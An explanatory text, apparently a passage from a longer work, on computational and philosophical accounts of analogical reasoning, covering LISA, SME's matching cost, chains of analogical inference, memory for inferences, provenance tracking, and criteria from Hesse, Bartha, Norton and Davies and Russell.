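SME can hold a whole description in memory while it looks for matches, which people cannot do. In *Relational Reasoning in a Neurally Plausible Cognitive Architecture*, Hummel and Holyoak describe LISA (Learning and Inference with Schemas and Analogies), a model that works within human limits. It is a network of units that behave roughly like neurons. Some units stand for features, such as *human*, *adult* or *emotion*, and LISA represents people and roles as patterns of activity across these units.

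The network has to distinguish "John loves Sally" from "Sally loves John", which involve the same features. LISA does this with timing. For "John loves Sally", the units for John fire at the same moment as the units for *lover*, and then the units for Sally fire together with those for *beloved*. For "Sally loves John", Sally is paired with *lover* and John with *beloved*.

Timing also limits how much LISA can consider at once. Hummel and Holyoak cite evidence that neurons joining roles to objects fire about once every 25 milliseconds, with a precision of 4 to 6 milliseconds. Only about four to six role-object pairs can take separate turns in each 25-millisecond cycle. "John loves Sally" uses two pairs, so working memory holds two or three such statements. LISA must therefore process a long analogy in small pieces.

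To find a mapping, LISA activates a few statements from one case. Their features activate similar statements in the other case, and the network strengthens the connections between units that become active together. For example, in one case John loves Sally, Sally loves Bill, and John hates Bill, and in the other Susan loves Tom and Tom loves Cathy. LISA connects John with Susan, Sally with Tom, and Bill with Cathy. When "John hates Bill" becomes active, nothing in the second case corresponds to the hating. LISA then performs copying with substitution and generation by recruiting unused units to represent the hating and connecting them to Susan and Cathy, which produces the inference "Susan hates Cathy".

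The memory limit helps explain why people find some tiny analogies hard. In one puzzle, Bill is smart and tall, Steve is smart, and Tom is timid and tall. Rover is hungry and friendly, Fido is hungry, and Blackie is frisky and friendly. The task is to match the boys to the dogs, and the boys' traits to the dogs' traits. Steve must go with Fido, since each has only one trait, and the rest follows. But "smart" is nothing like "hungry", so the meanings don't help, and solving the puzzle means considering more statements together than working memory can hold. Neither LISA nor college students solve it reliably. Yet LISA found sensible mappings between the 1991 Gulf crisis and the Second World War, with about 100 statements on each side. Its mappings closely resembled the ones people most often gave. In that case the meanings of the statements guide the search, because both sides describe similar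 events, such as invasions.

LISA has weaknesses as a source of conjectures. Markman pointed out in 1997 that it did not favour facts connected to a matching system, and that it could produce mixed inferences because it allowed violations of the one-to-one rule. Both behaviours could be changed, for example by making the units for connected facts fire more often.

### The cost of finding the best match

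Finding the best overall match between two structures is a form of graph matching that is *NP-complete*. With every known method, the work can grow explosively as the descriptions get longer. The 1989 version of SME built every consistent mapping. In the worst case, each description is a list of N unconnected statements with the same label. Any statement in one list could then match any statement in the other, so there are N! (N factorial) ways to pair them up. That is about 3.6 million for 10 statements and more than two billion billion for 20.

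Well-organised knowledge is much easier to match. If the statements use many different labels, few of them can match, and higher-order relations determine many correspondences at once. The size of the descriptions still matters. In five projects that Forbus and colleagues examined, other software generated most of the descriptions. Cases averaged 87 relations in one set of physics problems and 31 in a set of moral dilemmas.

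Newer versions of SME use a *greedy* method, which takes the best option available at each step and never revises an earlier choice. It starts with the highest-scoring cluster and keeps adding others that are compatible with it. The running time grows in proportion to n² log n, where n is the number of items in a description, so a description twice as long takes a little more than four times as long to process.

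This greedy search is fast, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best combination of clusters. Suppose three clusters have scores of 5, 4 and 3. The last two are compatible with each other, but neither is compatible with the first. The search starts with the cluster that scores 5 and can add nothing to it, although the other two would have given a total of 7. SME can produce up to three mappings by default, so it may find the better combination on a later attempt. If it doesn't, an agent could overlook a good conjecture even after retrieving the right source.

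LISA also reduces the work, by first selecting part of the source and then looking for a place to put it in the target. Gentner and Forbus object that an agent using this approach must choose what to project before comparing the cases, whereas SME can discover a shared pattern that nobody was looking for. They cite an experiment by Wolff and Gentner in which people judged metaphors such as "some suburbs are parasites" under time limits. With half a second to answer, people found the reversed version, "some parasites are suburbs", just as comprehensible, but with 1.6 seconds they strongly preferred the original. This fits a process that first aligns two cases without regard to direction and only later carries inferences from one to the other.

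### Too many inferences

Systematicity eliminates isolated facts, but a rich source can contain many connected ones. The water description in the example had only one causal statement. A fuller description might add that the flow makes the beaker lighter, raises the level in the vial, and wets the inside of the pipe. All three are connected to the matching flow, so SME would infer that the coffee gets lighter, the level of something rises in the ice cube, and the inside of the bar gets wet. Gentner calls this the selection problem in *Analogical Reasoning, Psychology of*, and notes that analogy would be useless for reasoning if people projected everything they knew about the source.

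One proposed filter is *goal relevance*, which Holyoak and colleagues have emphasised. An agent trying to keep the coffee hot would retain the inference about what drives the flow and ignore the one about the wet bar. In a 1996 study by Spellman and Holyoak, people who could interpret an analogy in two ways chose the mapping whose inferences served their goals. An agent exploring without a specific goal gets less help from this filter and might discard a result that later proves important.

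Mark Keane proposed *adaptability*, meaning how easily an inference can be modified to fit the target. The rising level in the vial is easy to adapt because the ice has a temperature that can rise. The wetness of the pipe is harder to adapt because a metal bar has no obvious equivalent. Keane kept the structure of the cases the same and varied only how easily a solution could be adapted. People were more likely to infer the solutions that were easier to adapt.

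A third filter is *support*, or how much of the matched structure an inference rests on. Forbus and colleagues added structural scores for individual inferences to SME to model how people judge plausibility. In the original example, the causal conjecture connects two facts the agent has already observed. If the agent has never noticed a flow of heat, the conjecture rests on the temperature comparison alone, and the program has to invent the flow, the thing that flows and the channel.

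None of these filters checks an inference against the world, so the false claim that coffee gets lighter as it cools could pass all three. In *Structural Constraints and Real-World Plausibility in Analogical Inference*, Smith and Gentner (2010) found that people relied substantially on structure when making inferences, but that plausibility also influenced them. Rejecting implausible inferences would remove many false conjectures, but Smith and Gentner point out that scientific discovery sometimes requires inferences that seem implausible at first.

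## What happens when copied statements are used as premises

An agent can reason from a copied statement, and it can also use the statement to find another analogy. The statement becomes part of the agent's description of the target, and the longer description may match stored cases that the shorter one did not. The agent can then reach conclusions that no single comparison would give it, but those conclusions rest on unchecked statements.

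### A chain of three analogies

Suppose the agent knows only that the coffee is hotter than the ice cube and that a metal bar touches both. It has never noticed heat moving between them. Its memory contains three short descriptions, which it uses one after another:

| Step | Stored case | What the case matches | What the agent adds about the coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pressure is higher in the beaker than in the vial, which makes water flow through the pipe. | The coffee is hotter than the ice (observed). | Something flows through the bar from the coffee to the ice. |
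| 2 | Cars flow along a road between two towns, and narrowing the road reduces the flow. | Something flows through the bar (inferred in step 1). | A thinner bar would reduce the flow. |
| 3 | A household that reduces its spending makes its savings last longer. | A thinner bar would reduce the flow (inferred in step 2). | A thinner bar would keep the coffee hot for longer. |

Only step 1 starts from an observation. The agent could not have begun with the road, because it had no flow to match with the traffic until it inferred one. None of the three cases yields the final conclusion on its own, and the conclusion is correct and useful to someone who wants hot coffee.

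The same first step can also lead to a false conclusion. If the agent matches whatever flows through the bar with grain leaking from a sack, it makes the earlier mistake of concluding that coffee gets lighter as it cools. It may then remember a shopkeeper who weighs a sack to see how much is left, and infer that weighing a cup of coffee shows how much heat it still holds. This chain is as well connected as the one about the thinner bar, so a structural score gives the agent little reason to distrust it.

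### Deep analogical inference

*Deep Analogical Inference as the Origin of Hypotheses* (Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues, 2018) proposes that people generate hypotheses through chains like these. Many theories describe how people choose the best explanation from a set of candidates, but not where the candidates come from. In the paper's example, two friends are on opposite sides of a crowded pub, and one puts her fingertips together to form a triangle. The other realises that she is going home, although he may never have seen the gesture. The triangle could also have meant a roof, a ship, or a wizard's hat, as an invitation to a role-playing game.

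The theory defines a candidate hypothesis as a set of five things, ⟨b, t, m, ρ, ι⟩:

- b is the description of the source.
- t is the description of the target.
- m is the match between them.
- ρ is the projection, which copies statements from b to t.
- ι is the instantiation, which replaces objects in t with the corresponding objects from b.

In step 1 of the coffee example, b describes the water, t describes the coffee and the ice, m pairs pressure with temperature, and ρ adds the flow. The step doesn't need instantiation, ι, because the agent already knows which objects it is reasoning about. Instantiation matters when the target is a general idea with blanks to fill in, such as a triangle that points in some direction.

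To build chains, Blokpoel and colleagues define a function called *analogical augmentation*, AA(a, k). It takes a description a and a piece of stored knowledge k, finds the most systematic match between them, and copies the largest possible structure from k into a. *Deep analogical inference*, D, applies this function repeatedly, using everything the agent knows, K:

D(a, K) = the union, over every k in K that matches a, of {AA(a, k)} ∪ D(AA(a, k), K)

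If nothing in K matches a, the result is the empty set. Because D also appears on the right-hand side, each enriched description becomes the input to further analogies. In the coffee example, a contains the two original facts, AA(a, water) adds the flow, and applying AA to that result and the road adds the effect of a thinner bar. D tries every piece of knowledge at every stage, so the chains branch, and the set also includes the chain about weighing the cup.

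The full theory applies D to both the evidence and each concept in memory, then checks for matches between any enriched version of the evidence and any enriched version of the concept. An observation can therefore lead to an idea it did not resemble at first.

Blokpoel and colleagues illustrate this with a laboratory game in which two players place tokens on a board of nine squares. Only the sender knows where both tokens belong, and she can communicate only by moving her own. If she has a circle and her partner has a triangle, she can't show which way the triangle should point by turning her token. Senders often pause on the partner's square and then step quickly back and forth between it and a neighbouring square. The partner could interpret this in eight augmentations:

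1. The sender paused for longer than her next move took, so the pause is a signal.
2. The square where she paused is part of the signal.
3. A line connects that square and its neighbour.
4. The line runs north to south.
5. The square where she paused is the location she means.
6. The line starts at that square.
7. The line has a direction, towards the neighbouring square.
8. The line therefore has an orientation.

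The partner matches this description with the idea of a pointing triangle and infers that the triangle belongs on the square where the sender paused and points north. Every augmentation except 1 and 3 uses something that an earlier one added, and none of the stored knowledge is about this game.

The same movement can have other meanings. Some senders use the number of steps to show how many times to rotate the triangle, and others use two repetitions to mean the opposite direction. Blokpoel and colleagues sketch a separate chain for each meaning, so the theory generates competing hypotheses and another process has to choose between them.

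The example shows that a chain can produce the right meaning, but it doesn't show that players think this way. The researchers wrote the descriptions themselves and say that many other descriptions would be plausible. Much of the stored knowledge is closer to general rules than to remembered cases, so the example is better evidence for chaining than for distant analogy.

### Seven requirements, one of them unmet

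Blokpoel and colleagues list seven properties that any account of how people generate hypotheses should have:

| Property | What it requires | How the theory meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropy | Anything a person knows could turn out to be relevant. | Any piece of knowledge can be a link in a chain. |
| Open-endedness | The set contains every hypothesis the person could in principle generate. | The function follows every possible chain. |
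| Novelty | The set can contain hypotheses the person has never had before. | Analogies carry statements from one field to another. |
| Groundedness | Each hypothesis has a definite connection to the observation. | Each hypothesis includes a chain that starts from the observation. |
| Sensibility | Each hypothesis could explain the observation in some context. | Only knowledge with a matching structure can add statements. |
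| Psychological realism | People could actually use the process. | Experiments support the matching and copying in each step. |
| Computational tractability | The process can finish with limited computing power. | The theory does not yet meet this requirement. |

The entries for sensibility and psychological realism are weaker than they look. Sensibility excludes only hypotheses with no structural connection to the evidence, so it would allow the idea of weighing coffee to measure its heat. The case for psychological realism relies on experiments about matching and inference, but most of these involve a single comparison and do not show that people make eight in a row.

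The tractability problem is severe. If 20 stored cases can extend each description, there are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, chains of five steps. If the concept on the other side also has 3.2 million enriched versions, there are about 10 trillion pairs to compare for a single concept. Yet people understand a gesture in a pub within seconds. Blokpoel and colleagues reply that a large or even infinite set of possibilities can be manageable if its structure makes it easy to search. They propose looking for restrictions that would make the theory tractable, but they have not identified any. In practice, an agent has to limit the length of its chains or the number of cases it tries, and either limit reduces the isotropy and open-endedness that the theory was meant to provide.

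A rival approach uses Church, a programming language for models of probabilistic reasoning, which can express any hypothesis that a computer program can. But whoever builds the model has to make sure that the hypotheses are sensible and relevant to the evidence. Deep analogical inference has those restrictions built in, but it assumes that the agent already has a large store of well-organised knowledge.

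The theory also lacks a way to distinguish copied statements from observed ones, which an agent would need in practice. AA outputs a single description that contains both kinds without marking which is which. By the third step, the agent's description of the coffee contains one temperature comparison that it observed and several statements that it did not.

### How errors add up

Suppose each step in a chain has a probability of 0.8 of being right, and the steps are independent. The probability that three steps are all right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, so an agent that is fairly confident of every step should be close to undecided about the whole chain. For eight steps, the probability falls to about 0.17. Raising it to 0.8 would require each step to be right about 97% of the time.

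Steps in a chain are often not independent, because they share assumptions. The general formula is:

P(all three right) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2)

Here P(2 given 1) is the probability that step 2 is right if step 1 is right. If the only possible error is in an assumption that all three steps share, such as that heat behaves like a substance, the steps are right or wrong together, and the whole chain has the same 0.8 probability of being right as a single step. At the other extreme, if the errors never coincide, each step is wrong in a different fifth of cases, and all three are right only 40% of the time. So when each step is right 80% of the time, the whole chain can be right anywhere from 40% to 80% of the time.

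Shared assumptions also matter when two chains lead to the same conclusion. Suppose each chain has three steps and each step has a 0.8 chance of being correct. If the chains are independent, the probability that at least one has no errors is about 0.76. If they share their first step, the probability drops to about 0.70. An agent that doesn't notice the shared step will overestimate the support for its conclusion.

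Faulty reasoning can lead to a true conclusion, so these figures are not the probability that the conclusion is true. For example, heat is not a fluid that fills a cup of coffee, but a thinner bar still keeps the coffee hot for longer. An agent can reduce the uncertainty by testing a statement in the middle of the chain. If it measures the effect of a thinner bar on the flow of heat, only the last step remains uncertain, and the probability returns to 0.8.

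### People remember inferences as things they read

An agent can allow for these errors only if it remembers which statements it inferred. In experiments, people often don't. Blanchette and Dunbar (1999), in *Memory for Analogies and Analogical Inferences*, gave students a text about a political debate, such as whether to legalise marijuana. For some students, the text ended with a comparison to the prohibition of alcohol, which had allowed criminal organisations to take over the trade. The text did not apply this to marijuana, so any such claim about marijuana was the reader's own inference. A week later, the students wrote down everything they remembered from the text.

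| Text with an analogy | Included an inference from the analogy | Mentioned the analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Long (about three pages) | 9 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Short (one paragraph) | 4 of 11 | 7 of 11 |

Only about a quarter of the students who read the long text without the analogy included one of these statements, so general knowledge doesn't explain the result. Most students who read the long text with the analogy included a conclusion drawn from it but left out the comparison itself. They may have remembered the comparison, but their accounts didn't show where the conclusion came from. The groups were small, and the short text produced no reliable increase in inferences.

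Blanchette and Dunbar (2002), in *Representational Change and Analogy*, used a recognition test in four experiments. People read about a target and then about a source, and later said which sentences they had seen in the description of the target. They often picked sentences that the analogy suggested but that they had never read. This happened after different delays, with an unfamiliar target, and when the source and target had little in common on the surface. Reading times suggested that people had drawn the inferences while reading about the source rather than during the test.

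Psychologists at Northwestern University tested whether people resist inferences that they dislike. They measured students' attitudes towards gay people and later had them read a passage about the acceptance of gay people in society. For half of the students, the passage also described the historical persecution of left-handed people. These students mistook 35% of the inferences from the analogy for sentences from the text, compared with 15% for the other students. The two groups did equally well on other kinds of sentences.

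Students with more negative attitudes towards gay people found the analogy less sound, but they were no less likely to make the mistake. Students who found the analogy unsound were no less likely to make it either. However, the comparison with attitudes involved only about 30 students, too few to rule out a modest effect.

A second experiment checked whether students were just responding to familiar wording. The researchers changed a few words in each inference so that it no longer followed from the analogy. Students who had read the analogy wrongly recognised 39% of the original inferences, compared with 23% for the other group. For the altered sentences, the figures were 9% and 10%. These experiments tested what students remembered reading rather than what they believed, and the researchers left open whether the students' opinions changed.

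In both sets of recognition experiments, the text set out the analogy. Another Northwestern study tested whether people also carry over information when nobody points out a connection. Twenty undergraduates read nine short stories. In one, a wealthy widow dies in suspicious circumstances and her niece books a flight. Half the students read that the niece was leaving the city where her aunt had died, and the other half read that she was travelling there for the funeral. In a later story, a wealthy man dies and his nephew flies to Rio de Janeiro, but the story leaves open whether he is fleeing or arriving.

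The students then judged whether the later story had stated certain information. When it had not, they still said yes 72.5% of the time if the information fitted the version of the earlier story they had read, and 25% of the time if it fitted the other version. Most students had noticed that some stories were similar, but 80% said they had understood every story without referring to an earlier one.

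The earlier story might simply have put an idea in the students' minds, without any matching of structure. The second experiment therefore put both possible ideas in each earlier story, in different roles. In one story, a scientist in a jungle finds a strange lizard, which turns out to be a new species in one version and deformed by pollution in the other. The explanation that is false for the lizard comes up three times later in the story, as the subject of the scientist's next project. The students then read about a marine biologist who finds a strange turtle. In 58% of cases, they said the turtle story had stated the same explanation as the lizard's, and in 31% they said it had stated the other one, even though the earlier story had mentioned the other one more often.

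The third experiment tested when people make the inference. The researchers added a sentence to each later story that made sense under only one interpretation, such as one saying the nephew was conspicuously absent from the funeral. Students took 137 milliseconds per syllable to read the sentence when it fitted the earlier story and 182 when it did not. Seventeen of the 20 students were slower in the second case. They had apparently filled in the missing fact while reading.

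These results seem at odds with the experiments on the general and the tumour, in which students rarely used a story unless someone told them to. But the stories of the two deaths share a topic, characters and events as well as a structure, and the students read both in one sitting. People may be most likely to copy statements unknowingly when the cases look alike. The study used only two pairs of stories per experiment, so it shows that the effect exists but not how common it is.

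### When the reasoning takes place in the source

Surrogate reasoning carries over only an answer, and the quality of that answer depends on how well the source fits the target and how well the agent understands the source. Gentner and Gentner (1983) tested this in *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds* with the water and crowd models of electricity. In the water model, a battery is a reservoir or pump and a resistor is a narrow section of pipe. In the crowd model, a resistor is a gate.

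The test was to predict what happens to the current in a simple circuit when a second battery or resistor is added, either in series (one after the other) or in parallel (side by side).

| Change to the circuit | Effect on the current | With flowing water | With a moving crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two batteries in series | Increases | Stacking two reservoirs doubles the height of the water and so the pressure. | Batteries have no clear counterpart. |
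| Two batteries in parallel | Stays the same | Two reservoirs side by side have the same height as one. | Batteries have no clear counterpart. |
| Two resistors in series | Decreases | Water has to pass two obstacles. | People have to pass through two gates in turn. |
| Two resistors in parallel | Increases | People often still imagine two obstacles and wrongly predict a decrease. | Two gates side by side let twice as many people through. |

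In the first experiment, 36 high school and college students answered these questions and reported how they had thought about electricity. Seven had consistently imagined a flowing fluid, and eight had consistently imagined moving objects. As predicted, the fluid group did better on batteries than on resistors, and the moving-object group did the reverse. Merely borrowing words such as "flow" from the source would not explain this pattern. However, the students had chosen their own models, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

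One person interviewed gave different answers to the same question about the same circuit, depending on which of the two models they used. With the water model, this person predicted that parallel resistors would reduce the current. When the experimenter suggested a crowd instead, the person quickly worked out that two gates would let twice as many people through.

In the second experiment, Gentner and Gentner taught 18 people one of three models: water with a reservoir, water with a pump, or a crowd of mice with a loudspeaker urging them on. The crowd model again helped with parallel resistors. In 93% of the crowd group's answers, the current was at or above its level with one resistor, compared with 63% for the two water groups combined. This standard was lenient, since the current actually increases. When people marked the amount of current on a scale, 71% of the crowd group showed an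 increase, compared with 50% of the pump group and 40% of the reservoir group, but in such small groups, differences this size could easily be due to chance.

The prediction about batteries failed. People who learned the reservoir model should have understood that two batteries in parallel produce the same voltage as one, but only 40% of their answers were correct, compared with 64% in the crowd group and 33% in the pump group. When the researchers looked at how well people understood the sources themselves, they found that the reservoir group had answered only 35% of questions about water flow correctly. Many people seemed to think of a single "strength" that is greatest near the reservoir and fades along the pipe, and they made the same mistake about electricity.

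Surrogate reasoning can therefore fail even when the mapping is correct. The reservoir is a good model of a battery, but these learners carried over their mistaken idea of a reservoir. The first experiment avoided this problem by excluding people who used a fluid model but misunderstood how water behaves. An agent that checks only whether the two cases correspond would miss such errors.

A model can still mislead people after helping them learn the basics. In *Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts*, Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues (1988) address misconceptions that analogies cause among advanced learners. In their work with medical students, they found that many shared systematic misconceptions about important biomedical concepts. A student might, for example, picture the molecules that contract a muscle as a crew of rowers. The picture explains how many small pulls add up to a large movement,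 but it also wrongly suggests that the molecules pull in unison.

As a remedy, Spiro and colleagues propose using several analogies for the same concept, so that one can correct what another gets wrong. In the electricity study, the water and crowd analogies lead many people to opposite predictions about parallel resistors. An agent that reached both predictions would have a question worth testing. If it had only one analogy, or several that shared the same mistaken assumption, no such conflict would prompt it to doubt its answer.

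### Keeping conjectures apart from observations

An agent can guard against these mistakes by storing each statement with a status and a *provenance record*, which lists the facts and inferences behind it. For the coffee, the records might look like this:

| Statement | Status | Derived from |
|---|---|---|
| A. The coffee is hotter than the ice. | Observed | Thermometer readings |
| B. Something flows through the bar from the coffee to the ice. | Inferred | A and the water case |
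| C. A thinner bar would reduce the flow. | Inferred | B and the road case |
| D. A thinner bar would keep the coffee hot for longer. | Inferred | C and the household case |
| E. The coffee gets lighter as it cools. | Inferred | B and the sack of grain |
| F. Weighing the cup shows how much heat is left. | Inferred | E and the shopkeeper |

The agent can still use inferred statements as premises, but whatever it derives from them also counts as inferred. Without this rule, the agent could treat a conjecture as a fact after one more step. The five-part hypothesis that Blokpoel and colleagues define contains most of what the record needs for one analogy. An agent that kept all five parts for every augmentation, instead of only the enriched description, could trace any statement back to the observations it started from.

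Suppose the agent seals the cup, weighs it while it cools, and finds no change. Statement E is false, so the agent must also withdraw F, which depended on it. Statements C and D did not depend on E, so they can stay. The agent should recheck B, because E followed from B together with the comparison to grain, and the test doesn't show which of them is wrong. Perhaps nothing flows through the bar, or something does but it has no weight that the balance can detect.

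If the agent later rejects B, it has to withdraw C and D as well, unless they have other support. Withdrawing a statement is different from declaring it false. D is true even if the agent's reasons for it were bad, and an agent that has compared a thick bar with a thin one can keep D as an observation. Each record therefore needs room for more than one justification. Programs called truth maintenance systems have done this kind of bookkeeping since the late 1970s.

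Surrogate reasoning needs the same treatment. When the agent draws a conclusion about batteries from its beliefs about reservoirs, it should list those beliefs among the premises, so that it reconsiders the conclusion if it finds out that it misunderstood reservoirs. The agent also has to keep these records when it summarises what it knows. If it keeps the statements but discards the other two columns to save space, it will be like the students who remembered a claim about marijuana but did not mention the comparison with alcohol.

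## How much support an analogy gives its conclusion

A provenance record shows where a statement came from, but not how strongly an agent should believe it before any test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* notes that "plausible" can mean either worth investigating or probable to some degree. An agent choosing its next experiment only needs to know whether a statement is worth investigating. It also needs some idea of the probability if it wants to use the statement as a premise. Darwin wrote that the analogy with breeding helped to make natural selection probable "in some very slight degree", which was reason enough to see how many facts it could explain.

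Counting similarities is an unreliable way to measure how much support an analogy gives its conclusion. John Stuart Mill thought that if two things agree in nine of ten known properties, the probability that they share a further one is 0.9. But the count depends on how someone divides up the properties, and people who argue for an analogy tend to list the similarities rather than the differences. Some similarities are also irrelevant. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. This similarity gives no reason to expect congruent line segments to gather in groups, as swans of the same colour do.

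Judging an analogy by its systematicity can also mislead. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests by analogy that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, which makes life more likely then than now. But the analogy gets a higher structural score for present-day Mars, because the score counts the freezing temperatures it shares with Antarctica as another match, even though cold makes life harder.

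### Hesse, Bartha and Norton on two analogies

Philosophers have proposed better tests, and two historical analogies show how they work. In 1610, Galileo reported points of light on the dark part of the Moon, just ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. Mountains on Earth catch sunlight in the same way, so he inferred that the Moon has mountains, and he was right. The other compares heat with a fluid. Water flowing between vessels keeps the same total volume, so the total amount of heat should also stay the same. Many scientists once believed this, but friction produces new heat for as long as the rubbing continues.

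Both conclusions began in Hesse's neutral analogy, the features not yet classified as shared or unshared. Hesse added three conditions to separate good conjectures from bad ones. The two cases must share observable properties, the copied feature must be causally related to the shared ones, and the target must not be known to lack any essential property of the source.

Galileo's inference meets all three conditions. The inference about heat arguably met them too, until people learned that heat is not conserved. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hesse then considered the whole analogy between heat and fluid flow unacceptable. This goes too far, because a difference in temperature still drives the flow of heat. Whether a difference is essential depends on the conclusion the agent wants to draw. The causal condition is also too strict. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve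 properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, such as its colour and crooked path. He predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning as they attract electricity, although he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the effect of points.

Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, starts with the source instead of the similarities. He requires a *prior association*, a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the feature to be copied. He also requires *potential for generalisation*, meaning there is reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target and no known difference that would break it.

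On Earth, a mountain peak lights up early because it rises into sunlight that passes above the lower ground. Nothing Galileo knew about the Moon ruled out the same explanation there. Water is conserved because flowing from one place to another neither creates nor destroys it. Friction creates heat, so an agent that knows about friction should reject the conclusion that heat is conserved. It can keep the conjecture that a temperature difference drives the flow of heat, because that conjecture depends on a different connection in the case of water. Bartha's test therefore improves on Hesse's because it applies to one inference at a time.

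However, an agent that knew nothing about friction would accept both conjectures about heat. The less an agent knows about the target, the fewer differences it can find, and the more easily an inference passes. This is tolerable because Bartha claims only that an inference that passes is worth investigating, but it would be a serious fault in a test meant to give probabilities.

John Norton, another philosopher of science, denies that any universal rule can justify analogies. He thinks local facts justify each one separately. The most important is what he calls "the fact of the analogy", a regularity that covers both cases. In Galileo's case, the regularity is that light and shadow work the same way on the Moon as on Earth. Together with the points of light, this supports the conclusion that the Moon has mountains. For heat, the regularity would have to be that heat and water are both conserved,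 which is false. So the inference never had any support, even when people believed it.

Norton's account gives the right answer in both cases, but only an agent that already knows the regularity can use it. Galileo had good reason to think that light behaves the same way everywhere, but the scientists who studied heat were still trying to find out whether heat and fluids obey the same laws. Bartha objects that in such cases Norton's theory gives the agent no useful way to evaluate the analogy.

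### When one matching case is enough

Sometimes an agent does know a regularity that covers both cases, and it may be strong enough to make the conclusion certain. Davies and Russell, in *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy* (1987), call such a regularity a *determination*. In its simplest form, property P determines property Q if:

(∀x P(x) ⇒ Q(x)) ∨ (∀x P(x) ⇒ ¬Q(x))

An agent can know that either everything with property P also has Q or nothing with P does, without knowing which is true. If it then finds one source with both P and Q, it can rule out the second possibility and conclude that any target with P also has Q.

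Most useful determinations involve properties with more than two values. Their general form is that for all x and y, if F(x) = F(y), then G(x) = G(y). For example, the make, model, design, engine, condition and year of a car determine its value. If Bob's car is worth $3,500 and John's is the same in all six respects, John's is worth $3,500 too. But if Bob's car is red, it doesn't follow that John's is, because these properties don't determine colour.

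In another of their examples, a program has to work out Jack's native language:

| Person | Nationality | Sex | Height | Native language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | UK | Male | 6 ft | ? |
| Giuseppe | Italy | Male | 6 ft | Italian |
| Jill | UK | Female | 5 ft 10 in | English |

To infer Jack's native language, Davies and Russell's program uses the determination that nationality determines native language, with an exception for the Swiss. It looks up Jack's nationality, finds Jill, who shares it, and answers "English". A program that counted similarities would choose Giuseppe as the source and conclude that Jack speaks Italian. The determination specifies which similarity matters, so Davies and Russell's program never compares heights. Determinations also save work: a program with a separate rule for the price of each of 7,500 car models would have to try 3,750 rules on average, but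 would need only four steps with one determination and an example of each model.

One objection is that the source no longer helps justify the conclusion, because the determination does that and Jill only supplies the value "English". Davies and Russell answer that supplying the value is a real contribution. If the program already had the rule that everyone from the UK speaks English, it could ignore Jill. They therefore require the background knowledge to be too weak to give the answer without the source, and a determination meets this requirement.

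That answer shows that the source is necessary, but it also implies that this kind of analogy is limited as a way to find new ideas. Someone has already decided that people have native languages and that nationality determines which one. The agent with the coffee didn't know what determines the flow of heat, and it used the analogy with water to find out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related problem, which is that researchers test drugs on animals partly because they don't know every factor that affects how a drug works, so they can't start from a complete list. Establishing a determination may be at least as hard as justifying the original analogy.

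Davies and Russell left open how a system should acquire determinations, although they suggested deducing them from other facts or estimating them from examples. Real determinations also tend to have exceptions. For example, many people in the UK grew up speaking a language other than English. *Determination, uniformity, and relevance* (1988) proposes a statistical counterpart called *uniformity*.

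### Calculating the fourth term

Another formal approach starts from *analogical proportions*, statements of the form "a is to b as c is to d", written a : b :: c : d. Suppose each letter stands for a single feature that is either present (1) or absent (0). In the standard definition, the proportion holds for exactly six of the 16 possible combinations:

| Pattern (a : b :: c : d) | Where the feature is present |
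|---|---|
| 0 : 0 :: 0 : 0 | In none of the four |
| 1 : 1 :: 1 : 1 | In all four |
| 0 : 0 :: 1 : 1 | Only in the second pair |
| 1 : 1 :: 0 : 0 | Only in the first pair |
| 0 : 1 :: 0 : 1 | Only in the second member of each pair |
| 1 : 0 :: 1 : 0 | Only in the first member of each pair |

In each row, a differs from b in the same way that c differs from d, or neither pair differs. Equivalently, a − b = c − d. For things with several features, the proportion must hold for each feature.

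If an agent knows a, b and c, it can often calculate d. Afantenos, Cortez Bernardes and Prade, in *Measuring analogical creativity*, illustrate the definition with "a puppy is to a dog as a kitten is to a cat":

| | Mammal | Canine | Feline | Young | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppy (a) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog (b) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Kitten (c) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cat (d) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

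The agent can work out the last row from the three above it. For instance, "young" goes from 1 to 0 between puppy and dog, so it must also go from 1 to 0 between kitten and cat. The equations 0 : 1 :: 1 : d and 1 : 0 :: 0 : d have no solution, because d would have to be 2 in the first and −1 in the second. *Analogical Proportions and Creativity*, by Afantenos, Prade and colleagues, uses the same calculation to generate descriptions of new animals.

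To predict something unknown about d, the agent needs a further assumption. If four cases form a proportion in all their known features, it assumes that they also form one in the property it wants to predict. Couceiro, Hug and colleagues, in *Analogy-preserving Functions* (2017), show that this can fail even for logical AND, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1. Imagine a vault that opens only when someone turns two keys, and an agent that has not yet tried both together:

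| Case | First key turned | Second key turned | Vault opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | No (0) | No (0) | No (0) |
| b | No (0) | Yes (1) | No (0) |
| c | Yes (1) | No (0) | No (0) |
| d | Yes (1) | Yes (1) | Predicted no (0), actually yes (1) |

The two columns for the keys match patterns in the list of six, so the cases form a proportion. The three known results are all 0, and only another 0 completes 0 : 0 :: 0 : d, so the agent predicts that the vault will stay shut. This prediction is wrong, even though all the agent's facts are correct and the proportion is perfect.

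Couceiro and colleagues proved exactly when this kind of error is impossible. Let f be the function that gives the property to be predicted, such as whether the vault opens, from the features x₁ to xₘ. The inference is free of error for every possible set of known cases if and only if f is *affine*, meaning that it has the form

f(x₁, …, xₘ) = α₁x₁ + … + αₘxₘ + α

where every α is 0 or 1 and addition is modulo 2, so that 1 + 1 = 0. In an affine function, each feature either never matters or always reverses the result when it changes. A stairwell light with a switch at each end works this way, since flipping either switch always changes whether the light is on.

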